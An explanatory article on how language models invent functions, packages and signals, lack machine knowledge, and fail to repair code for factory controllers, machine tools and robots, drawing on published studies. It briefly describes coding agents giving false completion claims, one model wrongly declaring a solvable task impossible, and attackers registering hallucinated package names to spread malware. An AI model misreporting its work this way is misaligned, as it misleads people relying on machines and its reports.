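# Hallucination, shallow domain knowledge and failed self-correction in AI-written code for physical machines

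## What are the three failures, and how does code come to move a machine?

Large language models, which power products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs on request. Some of these programs run physical equipment, including factory controllers that switch valves and conveyors, machine tools that cut metal, and robot arms that pick things up. The programs can go wrong in three ways. The model may call a function or read a signal that does not exist. It may know the programming language but not the machine. Or it may fail to find and fix its own mistakes. Ordinary software has the same faults, but a failed run on a desktop computer usually does little harm, whereas a machine may break a tool or hurt someone before anybody reads the error message.

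### How a model writes and runs code

A language model continues text. In an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, a model given the words "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly add "mat". It writes a program the same way, one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. Each token depends on the request and on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A high probability means that the program resembles what the model learned in training, but its content may still be false. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about generated code in general.

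Most programs use libraries or devices through an API (application programming interface), the set of functions and signals that a library or device offers. The public text that models learn from is full of material on the APIs of popular Python libraries, but it usually doesn't include the list of signals for a particular machine in a factory, so somebody has to put that list into the prompt.

On its own, a model only produces text. A coding agent is a model that also runs the code, reads the result and continues. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* summarizes the arrangement as "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in the company's own coding agent. It starts with the user's request. The model then calls tools, such as a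 command that runs a program, and uses the results to decide on the next step. Each turn ends with a message to the user, such as OpenAI's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generates this message too, and if it reports success when the task has failed, it is a false completion claim. A user can open a file to confirm that it exists, but a person or sensor has to check the physical boxes to confirm that a robot stacked them.

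### Three faults in one gripper

For example, an air-driven gripper on an arm might have to grip a metal part and lift it. One command closes the gripper's jaws, and a sensor turns on a "part held" signal once they hold the part firmly.

A code hallucination is generated code that refers to something that does not exist, such as a function, a package (a bundle of code that a program can install) or a vehicle signal. For example, a model might write `gripper.close_and_verify()` when the manufacturer never supplied a function of that name. Gao and colleagues define the term more broadly. Their taxonomy also covers a program that sorts a list by the wrong method, which most programmers would call a mistake. The narrower definition suits machines better, because anyone with the manual can check whether a function exists, while deciding whether a valid program does the right thing may take an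 expert and a test rig. Bugs are ordinary logic errors, in which every name is real but the program still does the wrong thing.

Even a narrow definition of hallucination has unclear cases. Gao and colleagues contrast `pritn("Hello")`, a misspelling, with a call to `calculateSquareRoot()` in a library that has no such function. Strictly speaking, `pritn` does not exist either. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, rejects both, but a human reviewer will spot the misspelling at once and may well believe that `calculateSquareRoot()` exists.

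Now suppose the model uses only real functions. Its program closes the jaws, waits half a second and lifts the arm, when it should have waited for the "part held" signal. Half a second may be enough when an engineer tests the program, but when the air pressure drops, the jaws close more slowly and the arm rises with the part half gripped. The model lacked domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the machine, its timing, its physics and the conventions of the trade, as distinct from knowledge of the programming language. An engineer who knows grippers would have added an interlock, a condition that must hold before a machine may make a given movement. The missing interlock is a bug that is hard to spot, because nothing in the text of the program looks out of place.

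When the part falls and the model is asked for a repair, it lengthens the wait from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, but the code still does not read the signal. The symptom may go away for a while, but the cause remains. This is failed self-correction, and it can follow either hallucination or shallow domain knowledge.

### Reviewing alone and repairing with evidence

People use "self-correction" for two different activities. In intrinsic, or unaided, self-correction, a model tries to improve its first answer without any new information from outside. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) test this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by prompting the model three times, first to answer, then to review its answer and write down any problems, and finally to answer again using that review. In feedback-based repair, the model changes its code in response to external feedback from a compiler,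 a test, a simulator, a sensor or a person. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that the literature used the same word for both activities and that many papers did not specify which one they were testing.

Unaided review might work because recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it, which Kamoi and colleagues identify as the hypothesis behind the simplest methods. Huang and colleagues counter by asking why a model that can produce the right answer didn't do so the first time. Some early experiments do little to settle the dispute because they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which protects every answer that is already right. Kamoi and colleagues class such designs as unrealistic, because nobody who needs a program written already has the correct version.

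A machine does provide feedback that is available in practice, but it gives much less information than a correct answer would. "Part held: off" shows that the grip failed, but not whether the wait was too short, the air pressure too low or the part in the wrong place. A longer wait is a natural guess.

People standing beside the machine need to know which of these errors will be stopped before it first moves. That depends on how the program's instructions reach the motors, which differs among the three main kinds of machine code.

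### Factory controllers: the scan

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that reads sensors and turns factory equipment on and off. Engineers use "the plant" to mean the equipment and material the PLC acts on. They often program PLCs in Structured Text, a Pascal-like language defined in the standard IEC 61131-3.

A PLC runs its program in repeated scans. In each scan it reads the inputs, runs the program once and updates the outputs. Instrumentation Tools' *PLC Operation Sequence* gives a typical rate of 10 to 100 scans a second. *Execution rules*, from the large controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation, divides the cycle into more steps: the controller reads its inputs, takes in shared variables, executes the program, sends out its own shared variables, updates the outputs, saves the values it must retain, handles messages and waits until the next cycle is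 due.

In the gripper example, the close command therefore reaches the valve only at the end of a scan. Air flows, the jaws move, and the "part held" input changes some scans later. Half a second of jaw movement takes 5 to 50 scans at the rates just given, and the whole program runs in each one, so it has to store how far the sequence has got. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, explain two features that make this easy to get wrong. Function blocks, the reusable units of a PLC program, keep their internal values from one scan to the next. The order of assignments also matters, because a statement can use a value that an earlier statement changed in the same scan, although the plant receives only the final output values when the scan ends.

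Before any of this starts, a compiler has to accept the program. It will reject a call to a function block that does not exist, but it may accept an invented signal. If the model declares its own variable called `PartHeld`, the program compiles even though no sensor feeds that variable and it stays off forever. The fixed wait compiles too. Chen and colleagues explain that successful compilation shows only that the program builds. An engineer can also write down a property, such as that the arm never rises while "part held" is off, and check the program against it with a verification tool, but the tool checks only the properties someone thought to write.

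Tests come in two forms. The simpler kind feeds the program a prepared sequence of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, as Chen and colleagues do after every scan. The "part held" input might be set to turn on at scan 20, for example, and it will do so even if the program never closed the jaws. In a closed-loop simulation, the program's outputs change a simulated plant, whose sensors supply the program's next inputs, so "part held" stays off if the program never commands the jaws to close. Only this second kind lets a wrong output cause a wrong input, and it is only as accurate as its model of the jaws.

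While the controller is running, its built-in safeguards mostly monitor the controller itself. A watchdog timer shuts the PLC down if scans stop completing normally. On Rockwell's controllers, a cycle that exceeds its set time raises a flag and continues, but no longer in real time. When the controller switches to Run, it also clears the digital outputs driven by its input and output scan, so they start in a known state until the program sets them again.

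### Machine tools: one line after another

Most machine tools and 3D printers run G-code, a line-by-line command language. The documentation for LinuxCNC, an open-source control system for machine tools, describes a typical dialect, in which each line consists of words and each word is a letter with a number. In `G1 X3`, the first word specifies a straight move at the programmed feed rate and the second gives the end point. An interpreter translates the lines into basic machining commands. *The NIST RS274NGC Interpreter* (Kramer, Proctor and Messina, 2000) describes one from the US standards institute. Users can print its output for later use or execute it directly on a machining centre.

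What a line of code does depends largely on earlier commands and the machine's settings. Many commands are modal, meaning they stay in force until another command replaces them. `G20` selects inches and `G21` selects millimetres. A program that contains neither uses the machine's current setting, so `X3` can mean 3 millimetres on one machine and 76.2 on another. LinuxCNC calls units perhaps the most critical of these settings. It also warns that a file without a proper end command can leave the spindle turning and the old settings active, so the next program may start in a dangerous condition.

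The interpreter reports an error when it reads an unknown code, or coordinates with no move to use them. A named variable that does not exist also stops the program, but a numbered variable that has not been set returns zero. A model that writes the wrong variable number can therefore command a move to zero without causing an error. If the gripper is mounted on a machine of this kind, the interpreter accepts both the fixed wait, which is the dwell code `G4`, and the proper one, `M66`, which can wait for an input.

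A human operator does most of the remaining checking. LinuxCNC recommends that the operator first home the axes, which gives the control a known reference position, then load the file and inspect a drawing of the tool path. The operator then mounts the material and sets the offsets, which define where the workpiece sits. The screen marks any program dimension that exceeds the machine's soft limits, the travel limits in its configuration, and the operator can step through the program one line at a time. Simpler controllers have similar checks. Easel, a supplier of software for hobby machines, documents a check mode that parses the code without executing it.

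The drawing omits rapid moves that come before the first move at feed rate, which matters on a first run. The tool can also hit something that it missed in the simulation if the tool length on the machine differs from the one in the simulator, according to CNCCookbook.

### Robots: programs that call motion functions

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave the third route its name. In robotics, a policy is whatever turns observations into actions. In Code-as-Policy, a language model writes a program, usually in Python, that controls the robot by calling perception functions ("where is the can?") and motion functions ("move the gripper there"). The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats code as the control interface between the model and its surroundings.

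Liang and colleagues prompt the model with the names of the available functions and a few worked examples. In one of their illustrations, a program moves a drinks can slightly to the right. A loop moves the gripper towards the can until a perception function reports that the can is in the gripper. The program then closes the gripper, reads its position, moves it 0.1 along one axis and opens it. The program is short and readable, but it does not check whether the gripper is holding the can after it closes.

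Before running a program, their system checks that it contains no import statements, no special variables beginning with a double underscore and no calls to two Python functions that execute arbitrary code. These checks protect the computer but do not restrict where the arm goes. The system can also parse the program and list the functions that do not exist. Unusually, a missing function need not count as an error, because the system can use a second prompt to have a model write it, along with any functions that the new one lacks. This works for a calculation such as the area of a box around an object, but not for a function that needs a grip sensor the robot does not have.

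Without such a step, Python offers little protection because it looks up a function only when it reaches the call. A program can close the gripper, lift the part, and then fail on an invented `release_gently()` while the part is in the air.

In the more recent *CaP-X* set-up (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives observations and writes a program that may contain many movements. The environment runs the whole program and returns any error messages and printed output before the agent writes again. Nobody resets the scene between attempts, so a dropped part stays on the floor. The main check before each movement is inside the motion functions. The agent names a position in space, and a motion planner, or a solver that converts positions into joint angles, handles reach and collisions.

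How much this catches depends on which functions the designers provide and how accurate their information about the scene is. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation from images and other media, attributes the difficulty to the gap between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and physical execution, which is continuous, partly random and subject to calibration and contact. A planner can confirm that the arm will reach the shelf without hitting anything, but if the gripper has failed to pick up the object, the arm will still follow that path unless the program checks the grip first.

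## How often do models invent functions, packages and signals, and why?

Of the three failures, invented names are the easiest to count, because looking up a name shows whether it exists. Published rates still range from about 2% to 40%. The studies use different models and tasks, and researchers disagree about what a hallucination is and what to divide the count by.

### Does a logic error count?

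Every name in the gripper program with the fixed half-second wait is real, but by some definitions the program still contains a hallucination.

*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the widest definition. It calls code a hallucination if it looks plausible but fails to run as expected or to meet the requirements, and it treats every code error as a kind of hallucination. The researchers tested code from 17 models and sorted the failures into four groups: mapping (confused data types and structures), naming (variables, attributes or modules that do not exist), resource (code that exhausts the memory or overflows) and logic. The fixed wait would fall under logic. Naming is closest to the narrow definition, which covers only invented names.

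*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) limits "hallucination" to failures to retain or recall information, and excludes errors of reasoning. Since nobody can tell the two apart from finished code, the paper counts only conflicts that are obvious without any working out. In its example, a program must compute a number sequence in which item 1 is 3. Setting item 1 to 1 is a hallucination, while a program that has the right starting values but reads an item before computing it also fails but contains no hallucination. By this rule, the fixed wait is a hallucination if the engineer asked for the lift to start once the sensor reports that the part is held, and a bug if the engineer asked only for a secure grip.

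Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, count logic bugs as hallucinations without that restriction. They examined code that six older models wrote for 230 tasks from real Python projects, and classed 36.7% of the hallucinations as violations of functional requirements, which include logic bugs. The review by Gao and colleagues is inconsistent about logic bugs. Its definition requires fabricated or unsupported elements and separates hallucination from ordinary error, but its table of categories includes "Logic Flow Violation".

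By the narrow definition, more than half of the cases that Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues counted are bugs, so their totals are a poor measure of how often models invent names. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, define a hallucination more neatly, as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. On three sets of Python tasks that require libraries, they found non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. Most of the models they tested were old or small, among them GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3. Their figures may include some bugs, because they identified hallucinations by four error messages, and one of these, Python's type error, also appears when a program misuses real functions.

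### Packages that do not exist

The best current figures are for packages, which programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and compared the package names with the registries' lists. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, against 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

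Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. About half the prompts are programmers' questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Each model answered each prompt once, in April 2026, giving 199,840 answers in total. Software then extracted the package names from install commands and import statements.

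In November, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate in the live registries, using two independent methods per registry, and repeated the checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented if no check found it, or if someone had registered the package only after the model generated the name.

Invented packages made up 3.63% of Claude Haiku 4.5's package mentions, the lowest rate of any model, and 5.02% of GPT-5.4-mini's, the highest. But GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of answers containing at least one invented package, 2.15%, while the highest share was 3.39%. GPT-5.4-mini refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

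The best of the five is therefore about level with the best model of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, had a rate of 4.80%, so the large gap between commercial and open models has gone, at least among leading models. These rates may be slightly too low, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and could be in the training data. They may also be too high for coding agents, which can search a registry before they write, because Churilov tested only single answers.

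Earlier versions of the same paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%. Churilov had checked the names against lists from 2025, which lacked packages registered later. Churilov had also counted some correct import statements as errors, because a Python package and the module it provides can have different names. The package PyYAML, for example, provides the module `yaml`. The revision cut Claude Haiku 4.5's count from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct imports, 51 referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were not valid package names.

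Weaker models invent packages far more often, and their measured rates depend more on what counts as an invention. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, some of them very small. Their combined rate for Python was 24.7%, but counting names from Python's standard library as inventions would have raised it to 32.3%.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, down from 127 in the earlier versions. This overlap helps attackers, who can register a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install it. The import then succeeds, and the program runs the attacker's code. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware.

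### Rust crates

Rust is a language for operating systems and other software close to the hardware, and its packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 Rust tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. The resulting code referred to crates 48,494 times, and 22.2% of those references matched no known crate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.2%, although it invented only 5.6% of its Python packages in Churilov's test.

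Part of that difference comes from how inventions are counted. Zheng and colleagues report that 45.5% of the supposed inventions are real modules, such as `thread`, that the code treats as separate crates. If the same share holds in their main run, only about 12% of the references name something that doesn't exist. Even that may be too high, because the ten most frequent "crates" include `tu32`, `trefcell` and `thashset`, which are Rust's own `u32`, `RefCell` and `HashSet` with a stray t in front. The extraction software probably misread a tab character, written as `\t`.

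A misplaced module still stops the program from building, so a programmer would count it as an error. But a different fix may help here than for an invented crate, because the module exists and the model only put it in the wrong place. A compiler message can point to where `thread` belongs, which isn't possible for a crate that nobody has written.

### Why a model writes a name that does not exist

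Gao and colleagues list many suggested causes, from vague prompts to noisy training data. Four relate directly to invented names, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The best supported explanation is that models build names from patterns. Python's `datetime.timedelta` function, which represents a length of time, accepts arguments such as `days`, `hours` and `weeks`. One model tested by Zhang and colleagues passed it a `year` argument. That is a reasonable guess, since a year is also a unit of time, but nothing in the process checks whether the name exists.

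If this account is right, an invented name should often be the model's most probable choice rather than a result of random sampling. Spracklen and colleagues tested this by rerunning 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each. The same invented name recurred in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. When they stopped the models from choosing improbable tokens, the rate of invented packages rose slightly. Liu and colleagues, who define hallucination more broadly, always took the most probable token and still found hallucinations in 1,134 of 3,120 samples.

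The invented names seem to follow patterns. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how models repeatedly gave `huggingface-cli` as the package to install, when the correct form is `huggingface[cli]`. The researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. In Rust, a third of the invented crate names lack a hyphen that the nearest real name has, such as `httpresponse` for `http-response`. Others come from outside Rust, such as `winuser`, which is from Windows.

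Similarity to real names can mislead as evidence, though. Zheng and colleagues stress that 86.5% of the invented names they studied, excluding misplaced modules, are within five single-character edits of a real crate. In a large registry, almost any short name is that close to a real one. Churilov found that even a two-edit limit matched 81 of the 104 shared names to a real package, judged that this showed little, and used a one-edit limit instead, which matched 54.

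A second cause is sparse training data, which leaves a model with little except patterns to go on. Spracklen and colleagues found a hallucination rate about 10% higher for prompts about topics that were popular in 2023 than for prompts about older topics, and they attribute this at least partly to the training cutoff. The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because models from 2025 and 2026, whose training data almost certainly covers 2023, still do worse on the same recent prompts than on the older ones. Their rates are 3.10% against 2.28% for the Stack Overflow questions, and 5.44% against 4.79% for the others. Perhaps less text has been written about the newer topics.

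The Rust results fit this account but do not test it. Within one family of models, increasing the size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) made no measurable difference to the rate. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the training data contains too little Rust for extra size to help, but they did not examine that data.

Libraries also change. A function may appear in version 2 and disappear in version 4, but a model's training text mixes all the versions together. Gao and colleagues give the example of `torch.compile()`, which fails in PyTorch versions before 2.0. *LibEvoBench* (2026) separates anachronisms, which are names that exist in some other version of the library, from names that exist in no version. This distinction is useful because an engineer can fix an anachronism by telling the model which version is installed.

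Models make a related error when they move old code to a new API. Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) studied this for Android in *Hallucination Inspector*. Models often recognised how the old call maps to the new one, but invented the imports, constructors and constants that the new call needs.

The last cause is scoring that rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better choice however small p is. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would earn p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should abstain unless its guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

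Gao and colleagues suggest that models produce plausible inventions partly because many evaluations reward answers over abstention. For code, the evidence is indirect. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were valid, three of them distinguished real names from their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. So the models often had some information against a name and wrote it anyway. This is consistent with having learned to guess, but it does not show that scoring caused the guessing. Simply training models to refuse more often also has drawbacks. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on almost a third of the prompts and still had the highest rate of invention among the packages it did name.

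### Stopping the wipers when the hood opens

*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) uses a small car-industry task that is closer to physical machines than packages are. The task is to write a Python program that turns off the windscreen wipers when the hood is open. The program has to use the Vehicle Signal Specification (VSS), a standard that *Software Defined Vehicle Code Generation* (2025) describes as both a syntax and a catalogue of vehicle signals, covering sensors, actuators and fixed attributes. The program needs only two signals: `Vehicle.Body.Hood.IsOpen`, which reports the state of the hood, and `Vehicle.Body.Windshield.Front.Wiping.Mode`, which turns off the wipers.

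The researchers tried three prompts. The first stated only the task, the second added a list of 20 signals for the hood and front wipers, and the third also supplied a code skeleton with the correct imports and gaps to fill. After each attempt, the model received the results of static analysis (a check of the code without running it) and any runtime errors, then tried again, writing up to five programs in all. Each program started with a score of 1.0 and lost 0.2 for a compilation or runtime error, such as a missing import, and 0.1 for using a wrong signal or mishandling one.

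The table gives each successive program's score for the three online models. Pavel and colleagues list Codex as OpenAI's 2021 code model, which is different from the current coding agent of the same name.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Task and signal list | 0.4, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 |
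| Task, list and skeleton | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Given only the task, all three models invented vehicle signals. The study names few of them. One likely case is `SystemState`, which GPT-4o's fifth program tried to use although the wiper object has no such attribute. Most of the errors the study lists involve the Python toolkit rather than the car. Codex first tried to import a function called `subscribe_signal`. When that failed, it tried `subscribe_to_signal` from the same module, which also failed. The error message ruled out the first name but did not supply the right one, so the model made up another from the same pattern. Fixing one error sometimes exposed or created several more.

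With the signal list, the models stopped inventing signals but still chose wrong ones. The task needs `Wiping.Mode`, but all three models picked `Wiping.System.Mode`, which is also on the list. Because both names are real, looking them up in the catalogue would not reveal the mistake. By the narrow definition, this error is a lack of domain knowledge rather than a hallucination. The models also kept inventing parts of the toolkit, which the list didn't cover.

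The skeleton removed that problem, and all the remaining errors were in how the models used the signals. GPT-4o first tried to command a signal that is not an actuator, then chose the wrong mode signal, and succeeded on its third program. GPT-4.1 assigned a number to a signal that takes text, and corrected this in one step. Codex began with the wrong mode signal and then wrote two programs that left the wipers running. After that, it reported that the task was impossible with the signals on the list. This was better than inventing a signal, but it was wrong, because the list included the right signal and the other two models had used it.

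A program can score well even when it fails at its only task. Codex's last two attempts scored 0.9, although they left the wipers running with the hood open. The scale measures how many errors remain in the code, not how close the machine is to behaving correctly. Seven smaller models that the researchers ran offline produced nothing sensible under any prompt.

This test used one small program, with a single sequence of repairs for each model and prompt, and newer models have superseded all of those tested. Its rates are therefore of little use today, and it can't show how far repair can go in general. The order in which the errors disappeared may still apply to newer models. A list eliminated the invented signals, a skeleton eliminated the invented imports, and the remaining difficulty was choosing between two similar real signals.

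In a newer test, a much stronger model than the wiper study's also chose wrong signals. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a system that asks GPT-5 to match events to signals on CAN FD, a network that connects the electronic units in a car. Software first shortlists relevant signals, and a validator then checks the model's choice. GPT-5 was right 90% of the time with 20 signals on the list, as many as in the wiper study, and 80% of the time with 50.

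*LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems* (2025) describes a similar procedure for driver-assistance functions. Its optional validator checks that each selected signal is in the full catalogue, which rejects `SystemState` but accepts `Wiping.System.Mode`. Both systems supply a list of signals, so neither measures how often a current model invents signals without one. There appear to be no comparable counts for robot libraries or closed vendor APIs.

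### Closed vendor libraries

There are several reasons not to use the 3.6% to 5.0% rate for invented packages as an estimate for a robot maker's library or a factory's signal list.

The most obvious reason is gaps in the training data. *Learning from Execution* (2026) notes that the APIs of private libraries are absent from public training text. The benchmarks in *To See is Not to Master* (2026), another paper on private libraries, use two libraries first released in 2024, because good results on a library that a model has already seen are weak evidence about one it hasn't. Both points suggest that a model working from memory will invent more names in a vendor's library than in a popular Python package.

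But an engineer can usually give the model the information it needs instead of relying on its memory, and what the engineer supplies can matter more than the choice of model. In the wiper study, a complete list of the relevant signals eliminated invented ones. Partial lists are less effective. For the eight models with a Python rate of 24.7%, retrieving relevant package information reduced the rate to 11.5%. Zheng and colleagues gave three models a short list of standard modules and the five crates that seemed most relevant to each task. The rate fell by less than two percentage points for two of the models and rose slightly for the third. A complete list is more practical for a small machine, whose signals may all fit in a prompt, than for npm, which has about 4.2 million packages.

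A list of names also doesn't explain how to use the functions. From a list, a model can learn that a gripper has a `close` command and a "part held" signal, but not that the program has to wait for the signal after sending the command. *Learning from Execution* argues that a model remains unfamiliar with how a library's functions work together even if it reads the documentation afresh for each request.

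A small rate of invented names can become a large rate of programs that contain one. A package rate covers only the few names that a program imports, whereas a machine program may use dozens of functions and signals. If each of 20 signal names had a 4% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the share of programs with at least one invented name would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same programs, so the true share would be lower.

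Code that calls a closed vendor library is also harder to check. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that static analysis tools detected between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The tools needed a machine-readable description of each library's functions, which the team could generate automatically for public Python libraries. If a vendor ships a closed library without such a description, the tools have much less to compare the code against.

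An invented name usually stops the program with an error, so it does less harm than many mistakes that run. Some APIs, however, accept an invented name without reporting an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public web APIs with requests that used a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of them ignored the filter, returned a success code and gave the count for the whole database. Whether a machine's controller would also ignore an unknown setting depends on its maker. If a gripper ignored an invented `max_force` setting, it would close at its default force without an error message.

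## Where do models go wrong in programs for factory controllers?

In programs for factory controllers, wrong behaviour is now a bigger problem than invented names. Chen and colleagues asked five models for 1,505 Structured Text programs and allowed no repairs. The compiler rejected 146. The first reported error was an invalid variable reference in 21 of these and misuse of a function block's interface in 4. Most of the others were malformed statements, declarations or expressions. Another 157 programs compiled and ran to the end but produced wrong outputs. Each task came with a list of inputs and outputs, which gives a model less reason to invent signals, as in the wiper study.

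The tasks belong to CycleBench, a benchmark that the team published in October 2026. Its 301 tasks are adapted from existing programs on GitHub and in earlier research collections. The model receives a description of the required behaviour and a list of the inputs and outputs, then writes a program. The benchmark runs that program and a hidden reference program, which defines the correct result, on the same inputs over 61,424 scans in total, and compares every output after every scan.

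Eight models attempted all the tasks, once directly and once with each of three published workflows that add planning and compiler feedback. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99% compiled but only 72.07% behaved correctly. GPT-5.5 did best when asked directly, with 96.68% of its programs compiling and 84.39% behaving correctly, so about one in eight of its compiling programs misbehaved. The standard is strict, counting an output that changes one scan late as a failure even if it only switches on a light.

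### Four scans of a shift register

One of the failures involves a shift register, a row of bits that each move one place on a shift command. A factory can use one to track which conveyor positions hold a part. This register has four bits, Q0 to Q3. On a shift, Q0 takes a new value from the input D0, and each other bit takes the old value of the bit before it. A set command turns all four bits on, and a reset command turns them off.

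The reference program assigns the bits in reverse order, starting with `Q3 := Q2` and ending with `Q0 := D0`. GPT-4o's program starts with `Q0 := D0` and works forwards.

| Scan | Command | Reference, Q0 to Q3 | GPT-4o's program, Q0 to Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift, with D0 = 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

At scan 12, the reference program copies the old 1s from Q2 into Q3, Q1 into Q2, and Q0 into Q1, in that order, and then writes the new 0 into Q0. GPT-4o's program writes the 0 into Q0 first, then copies Q0 into Q1, Q1 into Q2, and Q2 into Q3, so the 0 overwrites the whole register. The reset at scan 14 makes the two registers match again.

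If this register tracked parts on a conveyor, the controller would lose track of three parts for two scans. This would be harmless if nothing read the register during those scans, but a sorting gate that read it then could let the wrong part through.

A Python programmer could make the same mistake, so it is weak evidence of missing domain knowledge. Another failure has more to do with how PLCs work. The program controls a light with a motion sensor and an off-delay timer, which keeps the light on for a while after the motion stops. It calls the timer before passing it the current sensor reading, so the timer uses the reading from the previous scan and the light comes on one scan late.

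A reviewer sorted all 157 failures by their main cause. Of these, 76 concern how a controller carries information over time: the timing and order of calls (25), resets and priorities (15), retained values (14), detecting when a signal changes (13) and starting values (9). Another 43 are errors in updating outputs, 35 are errors in arithmetic or limits, and 3 are small numerical differences. The categories overlap, and a second reviewer agreed with the first on 33 of 40 sampled cases.

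### What a check of the last scan misses

A tester who compared only the outputs of the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 failures and counted 86.05% of the programs as correct instead of 79.53%. In 144 of the 157 failures, the outputs became correct again at some point in the same scenario, often because a later command overwrote the wrong value, as the reset did to the shift register.

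Checking more often helps, but it still misses some failures. Comparing every fifth scan, along with the first and last, missed 34. When Chen and colleagues moved the starting point of that pattern, the number missed varied between 19 and 44, so the result depended partly on which scans happened to be compared. Intermediate outputs matter as much as final ones because valves and motors respond to them as they occur.

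### Longer programs

Performance falls quickly as programs get longer. The table shows the combined results of all eight models, without any added workflow, on CycleBench tasks grouped by the number of lines in the reference program.

| Lines in the reference | Tasks | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.83% | 87.17% |
| 21–40 | 145 | 88.62% | 80.43% |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.92% | 54.63% |
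| More than 80 | 27 | 72.69% | 48.61% |

Between the last two groups, the compilation rate hardly changes, but the share of correct programs falls by another six points. Successful compilation is therefore a less reliable sign of correctness in longer programs. Length may not be the cause, because longer programs usually control more complicated behaviour. The longest reference program has only 170 lines.

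Evidence from other specialised languages also suggests that domain knowledge is part of the difficulty. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 such languages, including Structured Text, Verilog for hardware design and Lean for proofs. On average, 31.37% of the programs were valid in their language, but only 11.64% did the task. Among the four language features examined, the amount of domain knowledge needed had the strongest link with failure. Its correlation with correctness was −0.508, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation. The study covers only models with open weights, several of them small, so its absolute scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

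### What five attempts and a repair can gain

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the programs with a method called CycleGen. The model first writes a few tests from the requirement, each with the expected outputs after every scan. The same model writes five programs in a separate context, without access to those tests. Any program that fails to compile gets one repair attempt, guided by the compiler's messages. CycleGen then runs the programs on the tests and picks the one that does best.

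This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31%, using about nine times as many tokens. The simplest step, generating five programs and taking the first that compiled, raised the share to 79.94%, more than half of the total gain. Compiler repair and the tests added the remaining 3.4 points. Generating eight programs instead of five brought no further improvement. GPT-5.5, whose programs rarely failed to compile, gained only 2.3 points.

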